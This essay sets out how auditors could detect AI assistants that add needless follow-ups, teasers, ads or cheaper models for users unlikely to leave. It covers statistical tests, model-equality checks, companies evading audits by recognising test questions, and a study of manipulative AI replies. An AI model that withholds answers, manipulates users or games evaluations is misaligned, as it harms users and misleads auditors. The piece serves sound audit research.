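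The most useful comparison is probably between answers given with and without an export request. Anyone can mention a rival, but a user who exports two years of chats may be preparing to leave. The request appears in the company's records but not in the conversation the language model receives. If the answers change anyway, another part of the system must have passed the information to the model or chosen a different model.

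The auditor would score four things, starting with follow-ups that the user doesn't need. *Asking Forever* (Coalson, Fang and Hong, 2026) describes a simple way to find them. After each reply, a judge model decides whether the assistant has completely answered the original question. If it hasn't, a simulated user responds and the conversation continues. Four small open models averaged 1.0 to 1.1 turns in ordinary use, so an assistant that regularly needs two turns for similar questions may be withholding part of the answer. The auditor should also check how the final answer ends, because a teaser can follow a complete answer.

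A metric that only counts turns would penalize useful questions. An assistant asked to book a restaurant for Friday needs to ask how many people are coming, but it shouldn't need to ask anything to convert eight miles to kilometers. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) gives each task a hidden intended meaning and scores whether the assistant finds it, how many turns that takes and whether its questions address a real ambiguity. Models with similar success rates differed considerably in how many unnecessary turns they took and how well they timed stopping.

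Upgrade prompts and ads are easier to count. The auditor should record when they appear, since an upgrade prompt at a usage limit is less suspicious than one in the middle of a task with plenty of messages left. The last score measures how willing the assistant is to recommend alternatives. Experts would choose tasks where another product is clearly cheaper or better, such as a free tool that does what the assistant offers only on its paid plan. They would agree on the right recommendation before the test, and the people grading the answers wouldn't know which account had received them.

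Matched accounts should also receive their tasks at the same time and from the same place. Otherwise a difference could come from heavy traffic, a regional product launch or an update released between the two tests.

Creating hundreds of artificial accounts may break a company's terms of service, and the company might recognize the accounts as artificial. Auditors could instead recruit real subscribers and ask a random half to request an export. These volunteers already have histories and payment records, but they may not be typical subscribers.

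### How many conversations would it take?

Suppose an assistant adds an unneeded follow-up to 20% of its replies to one group of accounts and 25% of its replies to the other. The number of trials needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning the test will raise a false alarm 5% of the time if the groups don't differ. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. To tell 20% from 30%, the auditor would need about 290 trials per group, but telling 20% from 22% would take about 6,500.

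This calculation assumes independent trials, a single comparison and perfect grading. The next table drops these assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Trials per group |
|---|---|
| Everything ideal | 1,090 |
| Ten tasks per account, with slightly similar results within an account (correlation of 0.1) | 2,070 |
| Sixteen comparisons, with a stricter significance level for each | 2,000 |
| A judge that mislabels 17.5% of replies | 3,230 |

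Sixteen comparisons would cover four scores for each of the four pairs of accounts. The judge's error rate comes from Huang and colleagues, whose main judge model agreed with human graders on engagement hooks 82.5% of the time. Another judge, GPT-5.4, agreed with the graders only 57.5% of the time, while pairs of humans agreed 95% of the time. If a judge mislabels 17.5% of replies in each direction, true rates of 20% and 25% look like 30.5% and 33.8%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to about 3, so the auditor needs three times as many trials, and paying people to grade the replies may be cheaper.

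The wording of the tasks can also affect the results. When Huang and colleagues slightly rephrased prompts without changing their meaning, the verdict on engagement hooks flipped in 14 of 36 comparisons, more often than for any other behavior. Some of these flips may be random, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Matched accounts should therefore receive identically worded prompts, and the audit should use many different tasks.

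A university or consumer group could run a few thousand conversations, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can detect much smaller effects. With about 2.5 million trials per group, it could distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 20.1%. A system could learn from differences too small for outsiders to detect.

### Has the company switched to a cheaper model?

Counting ads and follow-ups won't reveal a worse answer from a cheaper model, because the answer can look normal. Researchers have developed statistical tests for this problem, mainly to check companies that sell access to openly published models such as Meta's Llama.

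*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares answers from a trusted copy of a model with answers to the same prompts from the company being tested. If both sets come from the same model, two answers from different sets should be as similar as two answers from the same set. The researchers measure similarity by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token, or piece of text. They then shuffle the answers between the sets many times and recompute the gap between similarity within sets and similarity across them. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, they conclude that the models differ.

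With about 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test typically detected compressed, watermarked and other altered models 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran it on 31 commercial Llama services and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had published. Each check cost less than a dollar. A difference could come from a software setting, so it doesn't prove that the service was worse or that anyone meant to deceive customers.

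Other tests need more access, such as the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which requires a local copy of the model. According to *DiFR* (2025), the auditor typically generates 100 local answers per prompt and uses the local model's probabilities to rank the company's answer among them. If the models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread. Resellers may also need checking, and *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines deceptive claims about which model they provide.

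*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper way to detect when a model changes. The test sends the letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible token. These values vary slightly between requests, so the test compares their averages. It can detect a single step of additional training. Checking a service every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents, compared with $146 for the test from Gao and colleagues.

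Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services hourly for more than four months. They detected nine likely changes across 14 services at one hosting company, Fireworks. The test can't distinguish a switch to a cheaper model from a change in hardware. It also had limited reach, since only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a popular gateway to AI models, provided log probabilities.

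A company could avoid detection in several ways. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish text from original and compressed models, but the classifiers did no better than chance. The test from Gao and colleagues also failed when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed model. A company could also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the better model. Special hardware could certify which model had produced an answer. In one trial on a busy server, it reduced tokens per second by less than 3%, but the company would have to agree to install it.

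Auditors have no trusted copy of ChatGPT or Claude, and the apps don't show users log probabilities. But the test from Gao and colleagues needs only two collections of text, so auditors could compare groups of accounts. They could ask the same questions from accounts that had and hadn't requested a data export, using temporary chats so that memory doesn't affect the answers. When shuffling answers between groups for the test, they should keep each account's answers together, because the company may have put accounts into different A/B tests. If the groups differ, graders would still have to check which one gets worse answers.

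A positive result would show that the choice of model depends on who might leave as well as on the question. It wouldn't necessarily mean that the company had hidden the switching, since ChatGPT openly switches between models.

### When leaving suddenly becomes easier

To detect this in a company that gives everyone the same burden, auditors need an event that makes leaving easier for many people at once. The release of tools for moving chats between assistants is such an event. Google's tool was available in the United States but, as of April 2026, not in most of Europe. If OpenAI had been setting ChatGPT's burden according to what users would tolerate, the burden should have fallen in the United States relative to Europe.

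Suppose the share of replies with unneeded follow-ups falls from 25% to 20% in the United States after the tool's launch, and from 24% to 23% in Europe, where the tool isn't available. The US share would probably have fallen by 1 point without the tool, as it did in Europe, so the estimated effect is a drop of 4 points. Comparing two changes takes more data than comparing two groups. To detect an effect of 5 points, auditors would need to collect about 2,200 conversations in each region before the launch and another 2,200 in each after it.

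The comparison fails if something else changed in only one region, as happened when ads reached different countries at different times. OpenAI might also have little reason to respond to an import tool if few people know about it or use it, so finding no change would be weak evidence that ChatGPT's burden doesn't depend on switching costs.

Auditors could also test for this by comparing subscribers in New York City, which has a new click-to-cancel rule, with similar subscribers in nearby suburbs. The comparison wouldn't work if companies simplified cancellation for everyone.

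Researchers can compare how an assistant treats the same person before and after a renewal date. Payment card replacement, which revealed how many subscribers stay through inertia, happens on a schedule unrelated to the questions people ask an assistant. A company often knows when a card will expire and the subscriber will have to decide whether to continue. An assistant optimized for the exit margin would lighten the burden on the subscriber in the weeks before that date and increase it again once they had entered a new card. Yearly subscriptions should show the same pattern around each renewal.

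Researchers could look for exit-margin optimization by asking volunteers to share their chats and renewal dates, then checking whether the assistant's behavior changes before renewal. Companies often send reminders or offers at that time, so the strongest evidence would be a change unrelated to billing, such as which model answers or how often replies end with a teaser.

### What only the company can see

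A company could settle much of this without artificial accounts. If the systems that choose ads, usage limits or models receive a prediction of who will leave, engineers could replace that prediction with a false one for a random group of users and see whether the burden on them changes. Everything else about those users would stay the same, so any difference would come from the prediction.

If a system isn't given a prediction of how likely a user is to leave, it might still work one out from the user's history. Investigators would then need to know how the reward is defined, including the weight of each part. A reward for completed tasks gives a system less reason to exploit loyal users than a reward for ad revenue minus the expected loss from departures. The definition should cover everything that shapes the assistant, because one team may train the model on helpfulness while another adjusts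 ads or follow-up suggestions based on retention.

A company's launch decisions show which goal it prioritizes when two conflict. Suppose a company ran 300 A/B tests in a year, and in 40 of them the version with higher retention did worse in a survey asking people whether they had got what they needed. If the company released the higher-retention version in 36 of those 40 cases, it favored retention, regardless of its written principles. Investigators would need records of every test, including abandoned ones, because the company could otherwise present only the launches that look good. They should also ask whether any version was chosen because it raised revenue from people who rarely leave.

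The best evidence on whether users benefit would come from a long holdout experiment. The company could give a random group of users fewer ads, no teasers and the best available model for a year, then survey both that group and users of the ordinary version. If the two groups came back equally often but the holdout group was much more satisfied, the ordinary version would be making users worse off in a way that retention doesn't measure. The survey would have to include people who had left, since otherwise it would cover only those who could tolerate the service.

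Surveys also need to wait long enough for people to find out whether the assistant's advice was any good. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) showed 120 people neutral and manipulative replies and measured the effects immediately, a day later and a week later. Manipulative framing made people more compliant and changed how much they trusted the AI. The effects faded over the week but didn't disappear, so a rating collected right after the answer would be taken when they were strongest.

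Outside assessors gained closer access to AI companies in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to place assessors inside the company, each with an agreed scope. Both companies let the assessors publish their findings but can remove confidential information, which might include predictions of which users will leave.

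So far, assessors have used this access mainly to check whether AI systems are safe and under control. METR, for example, tested how well OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally. None appears to have published findings on retention targets, ad load or launch decisions. Access to a model and its safety tests wouldn't be enough to judge exit-margin optimization if the relevant records belong to the teams that run subscriptions and advertising.

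### False alarms

A chatbot may treat a departing user differently because it is imitating people, as the companion apps probably were. Shop assistants and call center agents often try harder when a customer mentions a competitor, and a model trained on their conversations could do the same. Auditors could send the same messages to the bare model, outside the app. If it reacts the same way, the app probably isn't using the account's risk of leaving. The model may still have learned the reaction from user feedback, which only training records could rule out.

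Long-time users may also have different needs. An assistant that remembers that a user likes detailed explanations might reasonably offer that user more follow-ups. If a difference between accounts disappears when the auditor turns memory off, personalization is a more likely explanation than the difficulty of leaving. If the difference remains even for a simple unit conversion, different needs are unlikely to explain it.

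Ordinary discounts can also produce the predicted pattern. Many services give newcomers a free trial or higher limits, so brand-new accounts often get better terms than old ones. The proposed audit therefore compares accounts with six months of history to accounts with two years. Companies also publish standard offers for people who cancel, such as a 20% discount. These offers respond to departures, but everyone can see the terms and ask for them, so auditors should report them separately from secret changes that users can't request, such as a better model for those who have just exported their chats.
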